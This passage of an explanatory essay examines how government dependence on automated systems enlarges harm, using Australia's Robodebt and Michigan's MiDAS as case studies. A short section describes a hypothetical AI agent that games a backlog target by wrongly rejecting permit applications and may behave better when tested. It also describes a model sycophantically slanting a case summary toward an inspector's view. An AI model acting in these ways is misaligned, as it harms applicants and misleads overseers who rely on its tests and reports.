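# How Government Dependence on AI Systems Enlarges the Harm Done When They Go Wrong

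## How a fault in a system becomes an act of government

Government agencies use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, which tax returns to audit and which contracts to review, and increasingly to help write intelligence reports. Some of this software applies rules that officials wrote. A growing part of it is artificial intelligence (AI), meaning programs whose behavior comes from training on large amounts of data. Both kinds can handle routine cases far faster than staff could, but both can go wrong. A government can act on a wrong result in ways that a shop or a newspaper cannot, such as by stopping a payment, demanding money or opening an investigation. The harm grows with the number of people in the system and how long the fault lasts, and a fault tends to last longer when the agency can no longer do the work without the software.

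### The path of a decision

A tenant who works irregular shifts might receive a monthly housing allowance from an agency that fetches her earnings from the tax office each month. Those earnings may be wrong before any calculation starts, because the tax office holds last quarter's figure or a matching program has attached a stranger's wages to her name. Staff can catch such errors by comparing a sample of records with payslips, but many governments do not systematically check their data. Only 64% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, reported on data quality, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD warns 'institutional incoherence' is undermining members' digital ambitions*.

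Next, a program turns the data into a result. It may compare her earnings with a limit in the law, or it may contain a model that estimates how likely she is to have hidden income. The fault here can be a misread statute or a pattern in old cases that does not hold for hers. The time to catch it is before launch, when testers run the program on a few hundred cases that experienced officials decided by hand and look into every difference.

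A caseworker may then see the result. This helps only if the caseworker has human override, the legal and practical power to replace the system's decision. Legal power alone is of little use to someone with four minutes per file and no access to the underlying records. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, makes this check even less effective.

Once the letter demanding payment goes out, the wrong number in the database becomes a debt that the tenant must pay by a deadline. She can spot the mistake at once if the letter shows the earnings figure behind the demand, since she knows what she earned, but not if it shows only the sum due.

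If she neither pays nor answers, the agency deducts the debt from her next allowance, adds a penalty or hands the file to a debt collector. Other offices may copy the debt into their own records, and the fault then affects decisions that the original program had no part in.

A tenant's last resort is an appeal, in which a reviewer or a court reexamines the facts, but an appeal corrects only one case. Suppose the fault has affected 1,000 tenants and one in twenty of them appeals. The 50 appeals may go to a dozen different people and look like unrelated disputes. The agency stops the fault only when somebody compares them and sees the common cause.

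In the United States, federal agencies must now carry out several of these checks. An April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires them for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision. A legal summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, lists seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, remedies or appeals, and attention to feedback. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

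Intelligence agencies and small pilot programs are exempt from these practices. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The more an agency relies on a system, the easier it is to justify such a waiver.

Elsewhere the checks are patchy. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that, of 36 member countries surveyed, 14 require a risk assessment before deployment and 11 conduct audits afterwards. Only eight have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints, where a fault that everyone else missed would first appear.

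### Rules, risk scores, language models and agents

How hard it is to find a fault depends a good deal on the kind of system it sits in.

A fixed rule is an instruction written by a programmer, such as "reduce the allowance by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above the limit". The same input always gives the same output. Anyone who knows the law and can read the code can find a mistake in the rule, provided the agency lets them see the code.

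Developers produce a learned risk score by training a statistical model on past cases with known outcomes, such as ten years of fraud investigations. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores match those outcomes as closely as they can. The model then gives each new case a score, perhaps 0.83, and officials investigate cases that score above a threshold they choose. A lower threshold finds more fraud but also leads to investigations of more innocent people. Officials can't look up the rule the model uses to score cases, because nobody wrote it down. If investigators used to concentrate on one neighborhood, the records contain more detected fraud from there, and the model may give its residents higher scores whether or not they cheat more than others.

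A language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and is then trained further to answer questions usefully. It can take in a case file in any format and produce a summary, a recommendation or a finished letter. Its answer can change with the wording of the request, and it sometimes states invented facts fluently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that administrators can trace a conventional database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

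An AI agent can act as well as write. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes agents as systems that take in their surroundings and use tools to act on them, partly on their own, to reach a set goal. Many current agents are language models with access to such tools. *Governing with agentic AI*, by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), explains that agents differ from earlier tools because a person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. In the housing office, a language model would draft the letter and a caseworker would send it. An agent could fetch the earnings, reach the decision, send the letter and schedule the deduction, and nobody would look at the result along the way unless somebody deliberately restored those checks. The World Economic Forum (2026) lists eligibility assessment, fraud detection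 and permits among the tasks that suit such systems.

### Systematic error, sycophancy and misalignment

Model misbehavior means any output or action of an AI model that its operator did not want. It can have several causes, and no single check would find them all.

A systematic error is a mistake that a system repeats in every case of the same kind. Suppose the allowance program treats every child as an adult from the eighteenth birthday, although the law counts those still at school as dependents. Every family with an 18-year-old pupil then loses money every month. By contrast, a tired clerk who types 1,960 for 1,690 will probably get the next file right. A fixed rule can produce systematic errors without any AI, but testers can find such an error with a single well-chosen case.

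Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed or seems to want, whatever the evidence. For example, a tax inspector tells a model that a restaurant owner is surely hiding income and asks for a summary of the file. The summary emphasizes three large cash deposits and leaves out the loan agreement that explains them. A colleague who told the model that the owner seemed honest might have received the opposite summary of the same file. Tests with neutrally worded questions can miss this fault because it appears only when the prompt suggests what the user thinks or wants to hear.

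A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its developers and users intend. Suppose an agency tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of building permit applications. Training has taught the agent to maximize the number of closed files, so it rejects applications as "incomplete" over trivial omissions, and the backlog vanishes. This was not a mistake in execution, so a more capable agent would do the same thing more thoroughly, and might behave better while being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review backed by experts from more than 30 countries, observes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before deployment less reliable.

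When several models or officials get the same cases wrong, their errors are correlated, and a second opinion fails to catch the first one's mistake. If two offices buy the same model, the second office's answer is not an independent check on the first's.

### State capacity, dependence and two kinds of risk

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It includes the staff, records and skills needed to do so, and the less visible ability to notice when a program has gone wrong and fix it.

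An agency depends on an AI system when it could no longer do the work, check it or stop the system without serious disruption. An agency that uses AI heavily is not dependent if it still has trained people and a workable fallback. But skills can fade quickly. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* mentions a study in which clinicians detected tumors at a 6% lower rate during colonoscopies after several months of AI assistance.

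Technical risk is the chance of harm from a fault in a system's rules, data, training or aims. It is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call accident risk, which is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Technical risk also covers ordinary software with a wrong rule in it.

Structural risk is the chance of harm from the incentives, rules and institutions under which people build and use a system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched that brake off. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision. People disagree about whether the two kinds of risk can be separated.

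### Counting wrong decisions

A simple product gives the scale of a failure:

*wrong decisions before correction = cases per month × error rate × months until the fault is stopped*

The error rate here is the share of all cases that come out wrong because of the fault. The last factor is the correction delay, the time from the first wrong decision until the agency stops the fault. An agency that decides 50,000 cases a month with a 2% error rate makes 1,000 wrong decisions if it stops the fault after one month, and 24,000 if it takes two years. With an error rate of 0.5%, it would make 6,000 wrong decisions in two years, six times as many as it would make in one month at 2%.

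The number of cases matters just as much. Had 200 clerks shared those 50,000 files, each would have handled 250 a month. One clerk with a private misunderstanding, wrong in 2% of cases, would make 120 bad decisions in two years. Software gives everybody the same clerk. (So does a faulty handbook that all 200 follow, which is why mass error is older than computers.)

The correction delay lasts until someone notices the fault, someone with authority accepts that it is a fault, and the agency stops it. Weak state capacity makes faults take longer to notice. Dependence can lengthen all three stages, most clearly the last, because an agency with no other way to pay 50,000 people may keep a faulty system running while it looks for a repair.

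Total harm also depends on the loss per case and the share of that loss the state never repays. If each wrong decision costs a household $500 and 30% of the money is never repaid, the one-month fault leaves a lasting loss of $150,000 and the two-year fault $3.6 million. The true gap is probably wider, because delay tends to increase both the loss per case and the share never repaid. Over two years, debts collect penalties, people move away or die, and the papers that would prove a claim go missing.

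The formula is approximate. It assumes a steady caseload and error rate, and it counts decisions, so a tenant who gets a wrong decision every month for a year is counted twelve times. Measuring harm in money also leaves out much of what a false accusation does to someone. The formula is still useful for comparing failures that otherwise have little in common.

### How widely governments use AI

The most detailed official count of government AI uses comes from the United States, where most federal agencies must list theirs every year. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 entries, of which 445 are high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory does not cover the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

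Growth is harder to measure. Government Executive reports an increase of 105% over 2024, from 1,757 entries; Brookings reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Some of the rise comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it began to list research projects, a spokeswoman told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total also includes planned and retired tools. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number of deployed or piloted uses at 1,818. The entries also don't show how many people each tool affects. More than three quarters of the major agencies have given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an OMB official said at an event FedScoop covered.

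Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation lack some of the required information about safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether all the safeguards are in place. It also found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies disclosed the origin, so some of the knowledge needed to repair a system may lie outside the government.

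The OECD's survey found that governments in 35 of 36 countries use AI. Thirty-one use it for internal processes, 27 in public services and 13 in policymaking. Sixty-four percent use generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, so use is probably higher now. It has no data for the United States or Germany.

The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* reviewed 200 government uses and found long-standing rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning and, at that time, little generative AI. Some of the best-documented failures therefore involve no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt, for example, applied one wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

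## Robodebt: a wrong rule applied to hundreds of thousands of people

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government searched years of old records for welfare overpayments and demanded the money back, mostly without an official looking at the case. The scheme had several official names, but Australians know it as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran it through Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind the payments.

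The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. Few failures of automated decision-making have left such a full record of who knew what, and when. In its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

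### How averaging created a debt

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings every two weeks, and Centrelink pays less for a fortnight in which they earned more than a set amount. Someone who loses a job therefore gets help at once, even if they earned well earlier in the year. Employers, however, reported wages to the tax office as a total for the financial year and did not have to state more exactly when the person had worked.

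Robodebt compared the two records. When they differed, the department wrote to the recipient and asked them to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not answer, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the employment period, which was often the whole financial year, or 26 fortnights. Wherever the average exceeded the amount a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment, and the overpayments added up to a debt.

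A simplified example shows what this did to people with uneven earnings. A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no other income. He reports everything correctly. His wages for the year are A$26,000, which averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which he earned nothing. Suppose that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$150 (the real rates differed). Then:

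*false overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425*

*false debt = 13 × A$425 = A$5,525*

He owes nothing. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, the demand comes to A$6,077.50.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, and it would have done so for the warehouse worker if his employer had listed only the 13 fortnights he worked. But people who move on and off benefits often have irregular work. Averaging also works badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy.

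Averaging could also err in the recipient's favor, but only errors against recipients became debts. Under the same simplified rates, someone on benefits all year who alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and A$300 the next averages A$150 a fortnight. Averaging therefore gives no reduction in benefit, although the correct reduction is A$75 every second fortnight.

### What made the fault so large

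The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year, staff chose about 20,000 files that showed the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure alone was enough to create a debt. The Commission found that moving the process online was "critical to achieving the predicted savings", and that the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement".

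After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. It had good reason to expect trouble, because only about 40% of recipients had made contact in the 2015 pilots. The Commission concluded that, if the pilot results held at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. At 20,000 notices a week, that is some 12,000 doubtful debts a week, as many as the old reviews would have produced in a year if they had been equally unreliable. By 27 January 2017, the department's own figures showed averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

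The staff who still handled cases had little power to correct errors. A Centrelink employee told a journalist in January 2017 that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence already on file. The government publicly said the employee's claims were incorrect, but the department brought back a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation of some of those claims.

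Recipients now had to disprove the debt. In the Commission's words, they received an income figure "with the onus placed on them to provide details to contradict it". The overview in Tasmanian Times lists the obstacles. The department asked about wages from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Letters went to former recipients' old addresses. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

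People who answered the letter could still be given a wrong debt. The letter showed their wages for the year, and many confirmed the figure because it was often correct. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread those wages over fortnights in which they had not worked, and the debt notice did not explain the calculation. The tenant in the earlier housing example could easily spot a wrong earnings figure, whereas the warehouse worker would have seen a correct figure and an unexplained debt.

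The government's May 2015 budget already counted on A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from a package of welfare measures, most of it from Robodebt. The estimate started from 866,857 mismatches in three years of records. A mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the Commission thought that reviews of about 20,000 files for each year had probably already found most of the overpaid money. Managers nevertheless measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. The government extended the scheme twice, eventually to cover incomes up to 2017–18.

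Collection was largely automatic as well. The department deducted money from the benefits of current recipients who had not arranged repayment within 28 days. It could order the tax office to hand over a former recipient's refund, or a bank to hand over their savings, and the system generated the vast majority of these orders without an official's involvement. Private debt collectors pursued people who did not respond. The Commission wrote that many people with an alleged debt "heard of it first when contacted by debt collectors". It later recommended that the agency not normally collect a debt while the person is disputing it.

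### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing saying that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks the proposal prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the advice had changed, a finding he rejects. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

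By December 2016, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the country's main welfare council had written to the minister to explain how averaging caused them. The Commission also learned of several people who had died by suicide after the department alleged that they owed money. Their deaths did not lead either department to conduct a systemic review.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears disputes over benefits, was already correctly rejecting averaging. It had done so in about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017, according to another Federal Court judge, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The department could have appealed or changed the system, but it corrected the individual cases as the tribunal directed while, in the Commission's words, "otherwise ignoring the decisions". The tribunal did not publish rulings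 at this level, so recipients and their advisers could not easily find out that others had won on the same point.

An investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, made matters worse. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then, when pressed, handed it over with a false explanation. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticized technical problems but concluded that the rules in the software reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited the report against their critics for the next two years.

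In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The Commission found that the draft was "never put into final form or acted on". When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero instead of defending the method. The government prepared to concede only in September 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. It announced the end of the practice on 19 November. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the court declared the debt in a second case, *Amato*, invalid.

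The scheme had run for 52 months when it stopped. According to the Commission, its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017, but the scheme kept raising debts for almost three more years. Most of the delay in correcting the fault therefore came after people had noticed it, while officials refused to accept that it was a fault. Once they accepted this, stopping the scheme took about two months.

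The department could have stopped using income averaging at any time, since it had reviewed cases by hand before, which complicates the idea that dependence kept Robodebt running. The government had instead come to rely on the forecast revenue, and the longer it defended the scheme, the more money it would have to repay.

### Why the numbers differ

Published counts of Robodebt's victims range from under 400,000 to well over 600,000, mainly because they count different groups.

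| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Mismatches between tax and welfare records for 2010–13 | Tasmanian Times |
| about 648,000 | Members of the first class action | Murphy |
| about 433,000 | People with a debt based wholly or partly on averaging | Murphy |
| about 381,000 | Those among the 433,000 who repaid something | Murphy |

The first figure counts possible overpayments, and one person could have several. The class action covered more than the people whose debts were calculated by averaging. It also included people who had received a Robodebt letter and then sent in payslips or bank statements, from which Centrelink calculated their debt properly. About 202,000 members received nothing from the first settlement, either because their debt had been calculated from these records or because a proper recalculation showed they owed at least as much as they had paid.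 Another 13,000 or so had paid more than their recalculated debt. Together with the 433,000, these groups make up the 648,000. News reports give other totals, such as the 526,000 in Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*, that match none of these groups.

The 433,000 people's debts totaled at least A$1.763 billion, an average of about A$4,070 per person. The government collected about A$751 million of this. The Commission's figures are slightly lower, with A$1.751 billion in debts, of which the government collected A$746 million.

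Some recipients whose debts were unlawful had misreported their income and really had received too much. The government argued that this was true of four of the six people who led the class action. But it eventually cancelled all debts based on averaging, whatever a proper calculation would have shown. Nobody knows how many of the 433,000 people owed nothing, like the warehouse worker.

### Refunds, settlements and the cost to the state

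In May 2020 the government announced it would refund what it had collected through averaging, and it soon canceled the unpaid debts too. The class action continued, seeking interest on that money and damages. Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million in June 2021. More than half of the recipients got less than A$300 and one in four got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

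Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that between a conspiracy and a blunder, "one should usually choose a stuff up". The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the class sought to reopen the settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office, which means that officials knew their conduct was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both. The government settled before a court decided the claim. Beach considered the case stronger for the period from 2017 on.

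On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People who lost money to an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750. People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Claimants with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. So can people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for these assessments, 13 years after the scheme began.

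The government lost money on Robodebt. The Commission estimated that setting up, running and winding back the scheme cost A$971.4 million, or A$565.2 million after savings, according to the passage that the responsible minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. This 2023 estimate does not include the new compensation. The New Daily puts the total at more than A$2.4 billion, close to the sum of the canceled debts and the two settlements. That figure overstates the loss in one respect, since most of it is money the government was never entitled to.

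### What a learned model would have changed

Robodebt's software had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But a version without bugs would still have billed the warehouse worker for A$5,525, because the specification itself was wrong. Robodebt was a systematic error in a fixed rule and involved no model misbehavior. It is good evidence of what a government can do with a wrong result, but it doesn't help estimate how often AI models produce one.

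Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says "it is not the machine that failed" but human judgment about what the machine could do. The Commission attributed more of the harm to automation, writing that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). These views are compatible, because people chose the rule and automation let them apply it 20,000 times a week.

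If the department had instead trained a model on its past reviews to estimate which mismatches reflected real overpayments, the model might well have been more accurate than averaging, because those reviews would have included many casual workers whose records differed for innocent reasons. But staff had chosen the most suspicious files for review, so the model would probably have overestimated overpayments among everyone else. If the department had later retrained it on Robodebt's own results, people who had moved and never received a letter would have appeared in its training data as confirmed debtors.

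A learned model's mistakes would also have been harder to prove and undo. Averaging is simple enough to explain in a sentence, and a tribunal member needed only arithmetic and the text of the law to reject it. The same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone, so the government could cancel them as a group. A model's errors would have differed from person to person, and someone might have had to rework each case from payslips. Even with Robodebt, Murphy noted, sorting people into the settlement's categories required manually inspecting records.

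The Commission recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. The government accepted its proposals for a legal framework and an audit body, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, but an April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily complained that nothing had changed. Had Robodebt's rules been published, anyone who had ever worked irregular hours would have seen the flaw in averaging. To check a learned model, outsiders would also need test cases with known correct answers. The department would have had to collect those by asking employers what people had earned in each fortnight, which Robodebt was designed to avoid.

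## Michigan's unemployment system: fraud findings without a human decision

Nearly two years before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, the US state of Michigan was already spreading people's wages over weeks when they had not worked. Robodebt used the resulting averages to claim debts, but Michigan used them to accuse people of fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum.

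Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases on its own until August 2015. MiDAS followed "logic trees", or chains of if-then rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020).

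### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan law, a fraud finding requires both an overpayment and an intentional false statement or omission that caused it. A companion ruling, the District Court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, describes how MiDAS determined that each had occurred.

Claimants reported their earnings every two weeks, while employers reported wages by the quarter. The agency asked employers to break the total down by week. When an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total evenly among the quarter's 13 weeks and flagged anyone who appeared to have earned wages while drawing benefits. Staff could also open a case, for instance after an employer objected that a worker had quit.

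MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Three of the eight possible answers to the second question led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant had answered no to the first: "I needed the money", and the two stating that someone else had filed the claim or reported on the claimant's behalf.

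If claimants did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by mail, MiDAS also recorded that they had knowingly deceived the agency. Most of the fraud findings that the US Department of Labor examined in 2015 were made this way.

The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for the overpayment, a penalty and interest of 1% a month. The penalty was twice the overpayment for sums under $500 and four times for larger sums. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, calls the 400% rate the highest in the nation. If the claimant did not pay, MiDAS sent orders to seize state and federal tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

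Suppose a roofer earns $9,100 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, loses her job and draws $362 a week for the other six. Her employer reports only the total, so MiDAS credits her with $700 in every week. If $700 is enough to rule out any benefit, then:

*false overpayment = 6 × $362 = $2,172*

*penalty = 4 × $2,172 = $8,688*

The bill comes to $10,860. With Robodebt's 10% penalty it would have been $2,389.

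The method left traces in real files. According to the agency's notice to Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. It billed her for $4,706 and a penalty of $18,824. (Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her file shows how the averaging worked but does not prove that she owed nothing.)

### Why so many people did not answer

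MiDAS searched claims going back up to six years, so many questionnaires went to people who had long since found work and had no reason to check an unemployment account. The email alerts did not mention fraud or even eligibility. When the post office returned a letter, the agency did not record that the address was bad, and MiDAS kept sending letters there. The agency's previous questionnaire had warned people that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not.

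Two of the later notices had the same title and form number but different contents, and neither explained why the agency believed that the claimant had lied on purpose. Lawyers who challenged the findings discovered that the state had no evidence to support them, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

### Missing records and a rule about intent

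MiDAS also accused some people of fraud who had answered the agency or had reported everything correctly from the start, because it could not find what they had sent. The Detroit Free Press obtained appeal decisions and internal reports that point to a failed transfer of data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reprints the newspaper's findings. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, truthfully reported in August 2013 that he had quit his job. MiDAS still accused him of fraud, and the agency conceded at his hearing that he had committed none. Nathan Gazza faxed in a form, which went into a document archive that MiDAS could not read.

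A present-day language model could have read Gazza's fax and understood an explanation in a claimant's own words, which would have removed one technical fault. It would not have helped people who never received the questionnaire. They had sent no explanation for it to read, the agency's rule treated their silence as proof of intent, and MiDAS had no way to tell a lie from a mistake.

The agency wrote that rule itself. A software company, Fast Enterprises, programmed the logic trees, but an agency witness testified that only officials controlled their content. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had urged the agency to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant" to find fraud. It had also advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, which an examiner should then review. The agency did not adopt this safeguard. Even with it, an examiner who disagreed with the software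 would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been less work.

### Fewer staff and more penalties

The state wanted MiDAS to save money. Charette reports that one goal was to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff. *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, says the state laid off many employees and replaced them with the software. Meanwhile, the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. According to a September 2014 consultant's report, cases from the old computer system made up a third of the agency's workload, and the backlog was expected to continue. The agency had cut workers who might have noticed the errors while the software was producing more cases to check.

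Penalties also brought in money. The fund that held them grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The state later refunded about $21 million, so most of the growth apparently came from penalties that it never reversed. These figures do not establish that the state kept MiDAS running for the revenue, but an agency has less reason to look for its errors when they add to its own accounts.

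### What the state's reviews found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 fraud cases, according to Michigan Public. According to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database, the state first reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided and found that 93% of the fraud findings, or roughly 20,900, were wrong.

The 93% figure became the best-known number about MiDAS, and later accounts often apply it to every case. Kohl, for instance, gives it as the error rate for more than 60,000 findings. The full review produced a lower rate. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) covers 62,784 findings against people who had not appealed.

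| Group in the 2017 review | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The state reversed 43,928 fraud findings, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). In most of these cases, it concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. These claimants still owed the overpayment, but MiDAS had demanded up to five times that amount.

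### How much did the investigators help?

Findings were reversed about half as often when an investigator had taken part. Human review probably prevented some false accusations, but the table can't show how many, because the two groups differed in other ways.

Cases did not go to investigators at random. The computer-decided group probably contained far more people who had never replied, and the reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply, whether or not the claimant had lied. This raised the reversal rate for computer decisions without showing that an investigator would have judged those people innocent. The review also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through the appeals process.

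Even the division between automatic findings and those involving staff is uncertain. In early 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but by August its count was 22,589. In the lawsuit that led to the review, it estimated that only 14.8% of the findings might have come from what the claimants' lawyers called automatic decisions, whereas its own review attributed 64% to the computer. The file of another claimant, Hyon Pak, shows how hard it could be to tell who made a decision. An employee typed in Pak's old answers and opened the cases, and about four hours later the system moved them from "pending" to "closed" in a batch. One employee testified that she saw no sign of an automatic decision, and another swore that she had made the decision herself.

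The 44% is in some ways more troubling than the 85%. Staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, so they tended to make the same errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter. An investigator who accepts the average and follows the same tree does not independently check the decision.

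### Sixteen months after the first warnings

Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the agency, noticed the problem early. On 29 April 2014 the judge in Kester's case blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". That June another judge wrote that the agency's evidence against a claimant "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". The agency corrected such cases one at a time, as Centrelink later did with its tribunal losses, and kept using MiDAS.

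Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. It could do so without interrupting benefits because the rest of MiDAS kept running. Kohl writes that Fast Enterprises maintained that the system had worked as the state intended, and that officials asked about turning it off only after newspapers had made it a big enough issue. In November the Department of Labor found that the agency's practices had violated federal law.

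Spread over about 22 months, the 62,784 findings come to some 2,850 a month. In the formula for wrong decisions before correction, this gives:

*2,850 findings a month × 0.70 × 22 months ≈ 43,900 wrong findings*

If the agency had stopped after Kester's hearing, seven months in, it would have made about 14,000 false accusations. If it had continued for the full 22 months but sent every case to an investigator, and the 44% rate had held throughout, it would have made about 27,600. On these figures, acting on the first warnings would have prevented nearly twice as many false accusations as adding investigators. The calculation assumes a steady flow of cases and attributes the entire gap between the two rates to the investigators, which, if anything, overstates their effect.

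### Refunds, new rules and the *Bauserman* case

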